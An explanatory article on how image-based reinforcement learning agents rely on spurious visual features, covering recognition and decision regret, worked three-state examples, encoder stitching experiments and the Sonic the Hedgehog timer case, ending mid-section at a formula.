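# Generalisation failures of image-based reinforcement learning from spurious visual features

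## How an agent learns to act from images, and how it comes to rely on the wrong features

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward scores the outcome. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In image-based reinforcement learning, the agent's input is a picture, such as a video game screen or the view from a robot's camera, and nobody marks which parts of the picture matter. Such agents play many video games well, but they also have a characteristic failure. An agent can base its actions on something that happened to accompany success in training, such as a clock on the screen or the colour of a door, and do badly when the two no longer occur together.

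### States, actions and return

At every time step the environment is in some state, which includes everything that affects what happens next. In the table-tennis game Pong, the state includes the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state according to its transition function (the rules of the game), and the agent receives a reward, often zero. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

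The quantity to maximise is the return, the total reward over an episode, which is one game or one attempt at a task. Most algorithms discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about 35% as much if it arrives ten steps later. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that researchers usually train Atari agents on the discounted return but judge them by the undiscounted score, because training with discounting produces better scores in practice. Both numbers measure how well an episode went but carry no information about why an action was the right one.

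### The hidden state and the image

The agent seldom has access to the state. For example, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software that lets agents play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent has up to 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in the game's score. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, which together with the joystick input are enough to work out what happens next. Each frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, or 100,800 numbers in full colour, all computed from those 128 bytes and a small game cartridge.

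The agent sees the game through the observation function, the rule that turns a state into an image. The same state can have many appearances. For example, changing the ball's colour in Pong changes the pixels but not the game. An image can also leave out part of the state. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so researchers commonly give the agent several recent frames stacked together.

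In early experiments with simple linear methods, Bellemare and colleagues found that agents that read the console's memory did not outperform agents that read the screen, even though the memory holds the game's state. The screen lays out the game's objects in a way that raw memory does not, but it also contains many other regularities that a learning algorithm can exploit.

### Encoder, decision head and value head

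The usual network works in two steps. An encoder turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the representation, and a decision head then turns the representation into a probability for each action. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) call these steps recognition and decision in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The encoder is normally a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. In one of the paper's Pong agents, the input is four stacked grey images of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 512. The decision head is small by comparison, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

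Many algorithms add a value head, which predicts how much reward is still to come. These are called actor-critic methods, with the decision head as the actor and the value head as the critic. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and several of the cases below use it. The agent plays for a while and the algorithm records what happened. For each action, it compares the rewards that followed with the value head's prediction. It then changes the weights so that actions that turned out better than predicted become more probable in similar situations, and those that turned out worse become less probable. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one round. The algorithm also adjusts the value head's weights to reduce its prediction errors.

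In Hüyük and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic heads share an encoder, which is trained only by the corrections passed back from both. No one labels a "ball" or a "door", so the encoder learns to extract whatever improves the actions or the predictions. The critic's influence may be a problem, because predicting future reward well may require information that choosing a good action does not, such as how much of the level is left. In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues describe earlier work by Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus, who separated the actor's network from the critic's and tried to remove such information from the actor's representation.

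### Critical, irrelevant and spurious features

A robot learning to drive along a corridor without hitting anything must know where the obstacles are, so their positions are a critical feature. The colour of the ceiling lights is an irrelevant feature, because it makes no difference to which action is best. If a poster hangs on the wall just where the robot has to turn left around a cabinet, "turn left at the poster" works every time during training. The poster is a spurious feature, because it accompanies the right action in training but may not elsewhere. Hüyük and colleagues use a similar example, in which a robot memorises background landmarks as cues for its manoeuvres and gets lost on a course without them.

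The poster is spurious and also irrelevant, since removing it would not change the best route past the cabinet. Irrelevance depends on the task and spuriousness on the training data, so a feature can have both properties. Hüyük and colleagues built a maze around such a feature, a door whose colour does not affect how it opens but indicates its location during training. A spurious feature can also be relevant. In a ball game, the opponent's position may well matter for where to aim and still be an unreliable guide to where the ball is.

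The two properties cause failures in different ways. If the encoder passes on the colour of the lights along with the obstacles, the decision head may treat a familiar corridor under new lighting as a new place. When the encoder passes on the poster and omits the obstacles, no decision head can steer around a cabinet in a corridor without posters.

A visual feature can mislead a policy even when it is only imperfectly correlated with the correct action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if the book stood free and upwards if another book lay on top of it. The training data contained both motions equally often, but each appeared more often with one background colour. When tested against the white background associated with the sideways pull, the robot often pulled sideways even with a book on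 top, causing that book to fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded in 84%. This robot learned by imitating demonstrations and not from reward, so the case is related to reinforcement learning but not an example of it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) also lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the incidental cues that robot policies pick up.

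### Why reward does not separate features that occur together

Let x be the size of the turn that the obstacle calls for, and let z be a signal from the poster that equals x in every training image. Suppose the robot steers by the formula

turn = a·x + b·z

where training sets the weights a and b. The correct turn is x. Since z = x throughout training, every pair of weights with a + b = 1 steers perfectly: all obstacle (a = 1, b = 0), all poster (a = 0, b = 1), or any mixture. They produce the same actions and therefore the same rewards, and no amount of further training on the same corridor will distinguish them. In a corridor without the poster, z = 0 and the robot turns by a·x. With a = 1 it still steers perfectly. With a = 0 it drives into the cabinet.

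Something other than reward must therefore determine which solution training reaches. The standard training method, gradient descent, makes many small corrections to each weight, in proportion to the signal that the weight multiplies. If both weights start at zero and the signals are equal, a and b receive identical corrections and both end at one half. The obstacle alone then produces only half the turn the robot should make. If the poster's signal is three times as strong, so that z = 3x, the weights end at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, and the obstacle accounts for only a tenth of the turn. In this toy case, at least, the feature with the stronger signal controls more of the turn, whether or not it is the right one.

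Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a fuller version of the same problem. They used a classic control task with a linear policy and gave the agent the state in two forms, one common to all levels and one specific to each level. With a single training level, any division of weight between the two forms is optimal. For a one-step version of the task, they proved that gradient descent cannot remove the policy's dependence on the level-specific form, so some loss on new levels is unavoidable. In the longer task, the loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding linear layers reduced the loss without enlarging the range of policies the network could express, so architecture can affect which form the policy relies on even when reward does not.

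Real encoders are far from linear, and there is less theory for them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses image-style classifiers in a setting where the true feature is a nonlinear combination of inputs and the spurious one is simple. The spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when the correlation is at its maximum. It is plausible that this result also holds for agents trained on reward, but this has not been proved.

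The direct fix is to train the robot in corridors where posters and cabinets vary independently. In discussing test design, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) similarly point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy cannot learn that two factors vary independently if training ties them tightly together.

### What can change between training and test

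For a long time, researchers tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in, so the question of generalisation hardly arose. When the test environment differs from the training environment, the kind of difference matters a good deal. An environment has a distribution of starting states, a transition function, a reward function and an observation function, and a designer can change each separately.

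- **A change of appearance** alters only the observation function. Someone repaints the corridor; the robot, the cabinet and the route are as before.
- **A change of starting state** puts the agent somewhere new under the same rules. The robot sets off from the far end, or the cabinet stands on the other side.
- **A change of rules** alters what actions do or what earns reward. The floor is now wet and the wheels slip.

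Song and colleagues introduced the term observational overfitting for the case where an agent does well in training but fails when only the appearance changes. Their opening example was an agent for the game Sonic the Hedgehog that attended to the on-screen timer. Restricting the term to changes in appearance makes the cause of failure easier to identify, because the old behaviour would still succeed if the agent could recognise the situation. If the rules change, the old behaviour may be wrong, and if the starting state changes, the agent may face situations it never practised.

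Few experiments fit the definition exactly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogue, only 10 vary appearance alone. In their scheme, a level's layout is part of its starting state, so an agent in a "new level" usually faces a new starting state and often a new appearance too. Hüyük and colleagues define observational overfitting in the strict sense, yet one of their Pong tests changes where the game begins. Several of the cases below also mix changes in appearance with other changes.

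Minigrid and Procgen are two more commonly used collections of environments. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents Minigrid, a set of small mazes made of square tiles that hold walls, keys, doors and goals. The agent typically sees part of the maze from above, has seven actions and by default receives a reward only when it completes the task. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) presents Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates their levels at random, varying both layout and artwork. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels, usually 200 at the easy setting or 500 at the hard one, and is tested on levels drawn from the full range.

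### The generalisation gap

The ordinary measure of failure is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = return in training − return in the test environment

for one and the same policy, with no further learning in between. An agent that averages 10 points on its training levels and 4 on new ones has a gap of 6.

Cobbe and colleagues showed that agents can appear to train well and still have a large generalisation gap. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. When the levels came in random order instead, the agents proved to have learned almost nothing of general use. In a separate experiment that varied the number of training levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap.

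A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random will probably have a gap of zero because it does equally badly everywhere, and that the test levels may happen to be easier or harder than the training levels. If the training and test environments are identical, the gap is zero even for an agent that ignores the screen. This is a practical concern with Atari games, which are fully deterministic. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the current documentation of the Arcade Learning Environment, an agent can reach top scores by memorising a sequence of actions. The usual countermeasure is "sticky actions", which repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% at each step. For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test return.

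Even a large, accurately measured generalisation gap doesn't show which part of the network is at fault. A robot that never registers the cabinet can lose as many points as one that registers it but acts wrongly under the new lighting. Telling these failures apart requires splitting the lost performance into a part due to the encoder and a part due to the decision head, which Hüyük and colleagues call recognition regret and decision regret.

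## Separating representation errors from decision errors

Suppose an engineer froze an agent's encoder and attached the best possible decision head for it. Any remaining shortfall in return would be due to the encoder, because no head can use information it does not receive, while any improvement would be return the old head had failed to obtain. Hüyük and colleagues turn this idea into two definitions and then a procedure that researchers can run on real agents.

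### The two regrets

Write V(E, H) for the expected discounted return of an agent with encoder E and decision head H. Let V* be the highest value that any combination of encoder and head can reach in the environment, and let B(E) be the highest value that any head can reach on top of encoder E. Then:

regret = V* − V(E, H)

recognition regret = V* − B(E)

decision regret = B(E) − V(E, H)

Adding the last two lines cancels B(E) and leaves V* − V(E, H), so the two parts account for the whole regret. Neither part can be negative, because V* is a maximum over all encoders, including E, and B(E) is a maximum over all heads, including H.

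An encoder that copied the whole image into its output would have zero recognition regret, however hard the output was to learn from, because a perfect head could extract everything it needed. Low recognition regret therefore means that the necessary information is present, but not that the encoder has discarded anything or that an ordinary head will use the output well.

Recognition regret arises when the encoder gives the same output for situations that call for different actions. *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (Bennett, 2026) calculates this regret exactly for one-off bets with two possible answers. Suppose a representation is identical in two equally common situations whose correct bets are opposite. A wrong bet loses 80% of the achievable success in the first situation and 20% in the second. The best policy always makes the bet that is correct in the first and wrong in the second, which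 loses 10% on average. A policy that tosses a coin loses 25%, of which 10 points are unavoidable with that representation and 15 are due to the policy. Bennett proves that the same accounting holds for any finite set of such bets. In reinforcement learning, however, an action also changes which situations come next, so the calculation has to cover the sequence of situations the agent encounters.

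### A worked example with three states

Hüyük and colleagues do this for a very small environment with states 0, 1 and 2 and two actions, also numbered:

| State | Reward | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | state 0 | state 1 |
| 1 | 0 | state 0 | state 2 |
| 2 | 1 | state 1 | state 0 |

The agent starts in state 0. It should take action 1 twice to reach state 2, then alternate between states 2 and 1, which earns a reward on every second step. The agent receives only an image of a noisy digit, coloured red, green or blue according to the state, with a clock in the corner showing the time step.

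Let v₀, v₁ and v₂ be the expected return from each state under the best policy, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each value equals the reward in that state plus 0.9 times the value of the next one:

v₀ = 0.9·v₁

v₁ = 0.9·v₂

v₂ = 1 + 0.9·v₁

The solution is v₂ = 5.263, v₁ = 4.737 and v₀ = 4.263. Since the agent starts in state 0, V* = 4.263.

Now make the encoder unreliable. With probability 0.1 it ignores the digit and outputs a label picked at random from 0, 1 and 2. Confusing states 0 and 1 does no harm, because both call for action 1. In either of them the agent errs only when the label is 2, which happens with probability 1/30. In state 2 it errs when the label is 0 or 1, with probability 2/30. The best head still takes action 1 on labels 0 and 1 and action 0 on label 2, so the equations become:

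v₀ = 0.9·(v₀/30 + 29v₁/30)

v₁ = 0.9·(v₀/30 + 29v₂/30)

v₂ = 1 + 0.9·(2v₀/30 + 28v₁/30)

These give v₀ = 3.992. The recognition regret is 4.263 − 3.992 = 0.271.

In the final case, the head is also unreliable and picks an action at random with probability 0.1. Half of those picks are wrong, which adds 0.05 to the chance of an error in every state. The value from state 0 falls to 3.680, so the decision regret is 3.992 − 3.680 = 0.312 and the total regret is 0.583.

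Adding the two error rates slightly overstates the loss, because a random pick sometimes corrects a mistake that the encoder would have caused. Allowing for this overlap gives a value of 3.705 and a decision regret of 0.287. With a perfect encoder, the same head would lose 0.322. Decision regret therefore measures the value a head loses with its present encoder, and replacing the encoder can change it even if the head stays the same.

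### Agents with deliberate faults

In a real game nobody can solve the equations, so B(E) has to come from training. Hüyük and colleagues first tried this in a Minigrid maze and in Pong, on agents whose faults they had created. They trained every agent with PPO and repeated each experiment five times.

In one experiment, the agent had to take a random action with probability p during training. The researchers then froze the encoder's weights, removed the forced random actions and retrained the head to estimate B(E). Regret grew with p, and in both games most of it was decision regret. The encoders had learned what the games required despite the forced random actions.

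In the other experiment, the researchers masked pixels. They treated the mask as part of the encoder, kept the mask and encoder fixed, and retrained the head. This time, most of the regret was recognition regret.

The random-action result is more informative than the masking result. If the erratic behaviour had spoiled the encoder's training, a new head could not have recovered the lost return. The masking result was close to guaranteed because the head had already trained on masked images, so further training on them was unlikely to gain much.

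An ordinary agent's head has already been fitted to its encoder during training, so retraining it in the same environment would produce much the same head. The estimated decision regret would therefore be near zero for every agent. Separating representation errors from decision errors becomes useful when the researcher measures them in an environment where the agent did not train.

### Retraining in the test environment

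For that case Hüyük and colleagues define generalisation regret, which is the best possible return in the test environment minus the return that the old agent gets there. The best possible return is usually unknown, so they substitute the return of an agent trained in the test environment with the same algorithm. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a complete new agent in the test environment and measure its return there. Call this A.
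2. Take the encoder of the agent from the training environment, freeze it, and train only a decision head for it in the test environment. Call the resulting return B.
3. Run the old agent, unchanged, in the test environment. Call its return C.
4. Subtract. The generalisation regret is A − C, of which A − B is the recognition part and B − C is the decision part.

Generalisation regret measures how far an agent's test score falls below that of a new agent trained in the test environment, while the generalisation gap measures the drop from the agent's own training score. The agent in the earlier example averages 10 points in training and 4 in the test environment. If a new agent trained in the test environment averages only 5 there, the regret is 1, and most of the gap exists because the test environment is harder. If the new agent averages 10, the regret is 6. If, in this second case, the old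 encoder with a new head reaches 9, the encoder accounts for 1 of those 6 points and the old head for the other 5.

### Over-specific and under-specific representations

The split precisely defines the two failures in the corridor example, one caused by the lights and the other by the poster. When an agent has low regret in training but high generalisation regret, Hüyük and colleagues call its representation over-specific if the generalisation regret is mainly decision regret. The encoder still supplies the information the task needs, but it also passes on irrelevant detail, which leads the head to treat a familiar situation as new. They call the representation under-specific if the generalisation regret is mainly recognition regret, because the encoder then leaves out information that any head would need. They set no numerical threshold, so a representation with an even split fits neither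 description well.

Their appendix applies the definitions to the three-state environment. Training is as before, starting in state 0 with coloured digits. In the test environment the digits are grey and the agent starts in state 1, from which the best possible return is 4.737. (The text of the appendix gives the two starting states the other way round, but its calculations use these.)

Consider first an encoder that tells the states apart only by colour. It works perfectly in training. On grey digits it outputs random labels, so the old head takes action 1 two-thirds of the time whatever the state, for a return of 2.360. The generalisation regret is 4.737 − 2.360 = 2.377. The best head for random labels ignores them and always takes action 1. The agent then cycles through states 1, 2 and 0, and collects a reward on every third step:

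0.9 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁷ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.729) = 3.321

The preprint of the paper gives 2.989 instead of 3.321, but 2.989 is the value of the same cycle from state 0. With 3.321, the recognition part is 4.737 − 3.321 = 1.416, not 1.748, and the decision part is 3.321 − 2.360 = 0.961, not 0.629. The encoder's share falls from 74% to 60%, which is still the larger share, so the representation still counts as under-specific.

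The other encoder in the appendix ignores the digit and uses the time step. It outputs label 0 at time 0, label 1 at odd times and label 2 at later even times. These labels always match the true state in training, because a well-behaved agent is in state 1 at every odd time and in state 2 at every later even time. The head therefore produces the action sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If the agent starts in state 1, the same sequence takes it to state 2 once, for a discounted reward of 0.9, and then it moves between states 0 and 1 without further reward.

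A new head can fix this completely by taking action 1 on labels 0 and 2 and action 0 on label 1. The agent then alternates between states 1 and 2 and gets the full 4.737. The recognition regret is zero, so all 3.837 of the generalisation regret is decision regret, and the clock encoder counts as over-specific.

### How the label depends on the test

An encoder that ignores the digit altogether can still supply too much information. The clock is sufficient only because every test episode starts in the same state, so the head can infer the agent's position from the time.

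Suppose instead that test episodes start in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. The best possible return is then the average of 4.263 and 4.737, or 4.500. The old head averages 2.582. A new head can assign an action to each of the three clock labels in eight ways, and the best of the eight is to take action 1 every time, which averages 3.155. More than two-thirds of the generalisation regret now belongs to the encoder:

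| Encoder and test start | Best possible return | Best new head | Old head | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, start in state 1 | 4.737 | 3.321 | 2.360 | 1.416 | 0.961 |
| Clock, start in state 1 | 4.737 | 4.737 | 0.900 | 0 | 3.837 |
| Clock, start in state 0 or 1 | 4.500 | 3.155 | 2.582 | 1.345 | 0.573 |

Changing the starting rule has turned the same encoder, with the same old head, from over-specific to under-specific. Hüyük and colleagues' own experiments contain the same reversal. In Pong, where test games start at random points, they class an encoder that relies on a frame counter as under-specific. Both labels depend on the test environment as well as the encoder, so a claim that a network's representation is over-specific is incomplete unless it specifies that environment.

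The clock example also falls outside the strict definition of observational overfitting. Turning the digits grey does not change the output of an encoder that ignores them, so the whole failure comes from the new starting state.

### What the estimate requires

The procedure requires extensive training access to the test environment, because researchers must train both a complete agent and a new head there several times. A developer who can do that already has an agent that works in the test environment. The procedure is therefore a diagnostic tool for research, where it can show what kind of change to the training would help. It cannot predict how an agent will fail in an environment where nobody can train one.

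The "best" agent and the "best" head are also only the best that training found. If the new head trains badly, B is too low, and the procedure attributes to the encoder regret that a better head would have removed. If the complete new agent trains badly, A is too low, which makes the encoder look better than it is and can even make the recognition part negative. Hüyük and colleagues saw this kind of instability with very narrow encoders, for which PPO's results varied so much that they ran ten repetitions instead of five. In their coloured-door maze, an agent they describe as extremely over-specific had slightly more recognition regret than decision regret, contrary to their own definition.

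The measured split also depends on where the encoder ends. In Hüyük and colleagues' Pong agent, the encoder includes a fully connected layer after the convolutional ones. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) ends the encoder at the last convolutional layer and assigns everything after it to the head. Moving the boundary later can only raise the true recognition regret or leave it unchanged, since a later layer cannot restore information that an earlier one has lost. Two papers that draw the boundary differently could therefore report different splits for identical networks.

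A high decision regret also doesn't show that the head is the right part to fix. When the representation is over-specific, the head makes the errors because the encoder passes on detail it could have discarded. Retraining the head fixes the agent in one test environment, but an encoder that omitted the detail might prevent the same failure in the next one.

### Frozen encoders and probes

A less compute-intensive way to study the encoder is to train it beforehand, freeze it and test different heads on it. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, using a simulated robot finger that had to reach or push a cube. They trained 240 encoders to compress images of the scene into ten numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the image. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on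 top of them.

The encoders trained on images of a cube in eight colours, but the policies trained with only four of them. The researchers could therefore test on colours new to the policy but familiar to the encoder, and separately on colours new to both. A failure on the first set is more likely to come from the policy head, because the encoder has processed such images before. The researchers also replaced the cube with a sphere and ran some of the policies on the real robot. Many of the agents were surprisingly robust to these changes.

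Träuble and colleagues also trained a small network, often called a probe, to read facts such as the cube's position from an encoder's representation, and measured its error on colours it had not trained on. This error reliably predicted how well reinforcement learning agents using that encoder would generalise, and took about a thousandth of the computation needed to train an agent to reach the cube. However, the probe does not separate recognition errors from decision errors. Like a decision head, it is trained under one set of conditions and tested under another, so it can fail because the representation lacks the cube's position or because the probe learned to read the position in a way that depends on colour. Training a second probe on the new colours would distinguish these two causes, just as retraining the head would.

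*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for robot policies more broadly. The success of policies built on an encoder correlates strongly with how accurately a probe can recover the simulator's true state from the encoder's output. The method needs a simulator because the true state is available only there.

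The quality of the representation matters less when the head has plenty of data. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) introduces a way to score frozen encoders without training a policy, and compares the scores of 14 encoders with their success on 21 tasks. The correlation is strong when policies learn from few demonstrations but falls to 0.236 with the most demonstrations, probably because the extra data lets the policy make up for a weaker representation. In terms of recognition and decision regret, a natural reading is that most of the encoders contain what the tasks need and differ mainly in how easily a head can learn from them, and that more data reduces this difference.

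A frozen encoder can also put a limit on recognition regret without retraining in the test environment. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) reports how often agents succeed after the appearance of their surroundings changes. At the first level of change, a PPO agent that learned its own encoder succeeded in 52% of attempts. PPO reached 72% with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, a general-purpose network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. With two other pretrained encoders, I-JEPA and MAE, it reached at most 47% and 35%, so freezing a pretrained encoder does not guarantee robustness.

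TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, reached 88% on the same frozen DINOv2 features. An agent using these features can therefore reach 88%, so at least 16 points of the PPO agent's shortfall must be decision regret. The comparison does not show that planning made the difference, because the two agents also differ in learning algorithm and number of trained weights.

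Researchers can also examine the representation without any head. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a frozen encoder's outputs under training and test appearance while holding the underlying state fixed, so any difference comes from appearance alone. This directly tests for irrelevant detail in the representation. That detail does harm only if the head responds to it, and the encoder's outputs alone cannot show whether it does.

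### A puzzle in which only the pictures change

Other researchers separate representation errors from decision errors by designing the environment instead of analysing the network's components. Procgen is poorly suited to this because its levels vary in both appearance and layout. *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games* (2023) presents a modified version in which researchers can separately adjust how hard it is to perceive what matters and how hard it is to discover which actions earn reward.

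de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, go further and keep everything except the pictures fixed. Their environment is the familiar puzzle with eight sliding tiles and one gap in a 3 × 3 grid. The tiles are pieces of a photograph, and the agent has to restore the picture. Its reward at each step depends on how far the tiles are from their proper places. Before training, the researchers draw a pool of photographs, and each episode uses one of them. A larger pool makes the images more varied, while the roughly 181,000 possible arrangements, the four moves and the reward all stay the same.

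de Oliveira and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, including PPO, for up to 10 million steps each. Larger pools required more training. Agents that had mastered their training photographs failed on new ones, even when they had trained on larger pools. Several specialised methods for learning representations did worse than simple data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Probe accuracy again correlated strongly with performance on the task.

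The researchers conclude that the added difficulty comes from learning representations. The design shows that the difficulty comes from the images, but not that the encoder is at fault. When a new photograph changes the encoder's output, the head may fail even if the output still contains the position of every tile. A new photograph also changes the task, because the agent can no longer rely on having memorised where each piece belongs and has to work this out from how the pieces fit together. Freezing the encoder and retraining only the head on the new photographs would show how much of the failure comes from each.

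### Joining separately trained encoders and heads

*R3L* shows that joining a good encoder from one agent to a good head from another normally fails to produce a good agent. It should succeed if encoders and heads were separate parts with separate faults. The experiments use CarRacing, a game in which the agent drives round a track seen from above. Ordinary agents trained on green grass score 829 ± 54. When Ricciardi and colleagues joined the encoder of one such agent to the head of another that differed only in its random seed, the average fell to 175 ± 304.

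Neither the encoder nor the head was defective, since each had worked well in its original pairing. But each encoder learns its own arbitrary way of arranging information in the numbers it outputs, and a head learns to use only the arrangement it trained with. *R3L* instead gives the head a description of each image based on its similarity to a fixed set of reference frames. These similarities are much the same across encoders. Agents assembled this way scored 781 ± 108, but their parts had to be trained with the new description from the start.

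Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues removed that requirement in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025). They collected pairs of matching frames, for instance by replaying the same actions on a green and on a red track. From these pairs they calculated an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that converts one encoder's outputs into the form the other head was trained on. The conversion raised the average cosine similarity between outputs for matching frames from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. With the map, the joined green-grass agents scored 822 ± 62, about as well as the originals.

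The map and the old head together amount to a new head for the borrowed encoder, and they recovered nearly all of the lost return. Almost the entire loss was therefore decision regret, even though that head had performed excellently with its original encoder. High decision regret can arise simply because the head is receiving familiar information in an unfamiliar form.

A failure to join two parts is much weaker evidence. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently, the original agents scored 221 ± 86 against a white background. Parts joined directly scored −413 ± 72, and the map raised this only to 19 ± 56. The encoders had enough information, since they had supported good landings with their own heads. More likely, small errors in the map are enough to cause a crash, an explanation Ricciardi and colleagues also favour. The method also needs matching frames, which are hard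 to obtain when the environment is random or when nobody can reproduce the same situation under two appearances.

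## Sonic the Hedgehog: an agent that reads the timer

In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, the player runs and jumps from left to right through levels with ramps, springs and enemies. A scoreboard in the top-left corner includes a timer. Song and colleagues used this game to introduce the idea of observational overfitting, after finding that agents trained on it relied on the scoreboard and the scenery.

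The levels came from the benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), which has 47 training levels and 11 test levels from three Sonic games. The reward is proportional to the distance travelled to the right. Reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 points, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed. Four people who had practised on the training levels averaged 7,438 on the test levels. Most test levels reuse the artwork and objects of training levels in a new layout, so the test changes more than appearance and does not fit the strict definition of observational overfitting.

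### What the scoreboard contributed

Song and colleagues trained agents until they averaged 5,000 points and then ran them on the test levels. They used two standard encoders: NatureCNN, which has three convolutional layers, and IMPALA, a deeper network with shortcut connections between its layers. They also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Song and colleagues give these mean test rewards, each with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs:

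| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard hidden | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

In another experiment, an agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached 5,000 points in training. As with the clock encoder in the three-state example, the time indicates the agent's position as long as it follows the same route. The agent can learn to jump at 12 seconds instead of when it reaches the spikes. The frame counter in Hüyük and colleagues' Pong experiments is a similar cue.

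One of the original benchmark's baselines had already scored points without looking at the screen. This scripted algorithm, called JERK, tries sequences of running and jumping and replays those that scored best. With a million time steps of practice on each test level, it averaged 1,904 points, while PPO agents learning from images averaged 1,489. The benchmark randomly delays a quarter of all actions by one frame, about a sixtieth of a second, but this was too little to make replaying useless.

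The scoreboard-only agent shows that an agent can reach a training score of 5,000 using the timer, but not that an agent with the full screen uses it that way. Some of the scoreboard-only agent's points may also have come from a general habit of running right. Every level starts with much the same scoreboard, so this agent has to begin every level in much the same way.

Hiding the scoreboard is a more direct test, because it removes the cue without changing the rest of the picture. The gains of 89 and 120 points are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, so the scoreboard probably did some harm. But they equal only 2% to 3% of the drop from 5,000 points in training to about 1,100 in testing. The training and test scores are not strictly comparable, because Song and colleagues divided the test levels into several starting positions. Even so, most of the failure must have had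 other causes, such as unfamiliar layouts and other misleading cues.

These experiments do not separate recognition regret from decision regret, because Song and colleagues did not retrain decision heads on the test levels. A head whose encoder saw only the scoreboard reached 5,000 points on 47 levels, so a new head might do similarly well on the 11 test levels. In that case, much of the loss would count as decision regret rather than recognition regret.

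### Why clouds and textures track progress

Song and colleagues also produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted clouds and background textures as well as the timer. In a side-scrolling game the camera follows the player, so the scenery slides left as Sonic moves right. The distance it has moved indicates how far Sonic has travelled, which is what the reward measures.

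Scenery tracks Sonic's position more reliably than the timer does. If an enemy delays him by two seconds, the timer no longer matches his position, but the background still does. On a test level with familiar artwork and a new layout, however, the same background may appear above different ground, so an agent that has learned to jump at a certain rock pattern may jump in the wrong place.

The saliency method comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which tested it on agents known to depend on a false cue. The researchers trained some agents on Atari frames with "hint pixels" at the top that revealed an expert's most likely action, and others with random hints. The maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games. Saliency maps are less reliable when the cue isn't known in advance. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found that a pattern that seemed obvious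 in one Atari agent's maps almost disappeared when measured. Song and colleagues also tested the scoreboard by hiding it, so the evidence about the scoreboard is stronger than the evidence about the clouds.

A rectangle can hide the scoreboard because the scoreboard never moves, but clouds and textures appear all over the screen. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more general remedy. During training, their method randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the output of the last convolutional layer, so a feature's exact location becomes a less reliable cue. They report better generalisation on Procgen than with competing methods. In a separate experiment that trained on one collection of handwritten digits and tested on another, the method raised accuracy from 81.6% to 91.2%.

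### Dividing the image into f and g

To study the problem without changing layouts, Song and colleagues describe each image with a formula:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

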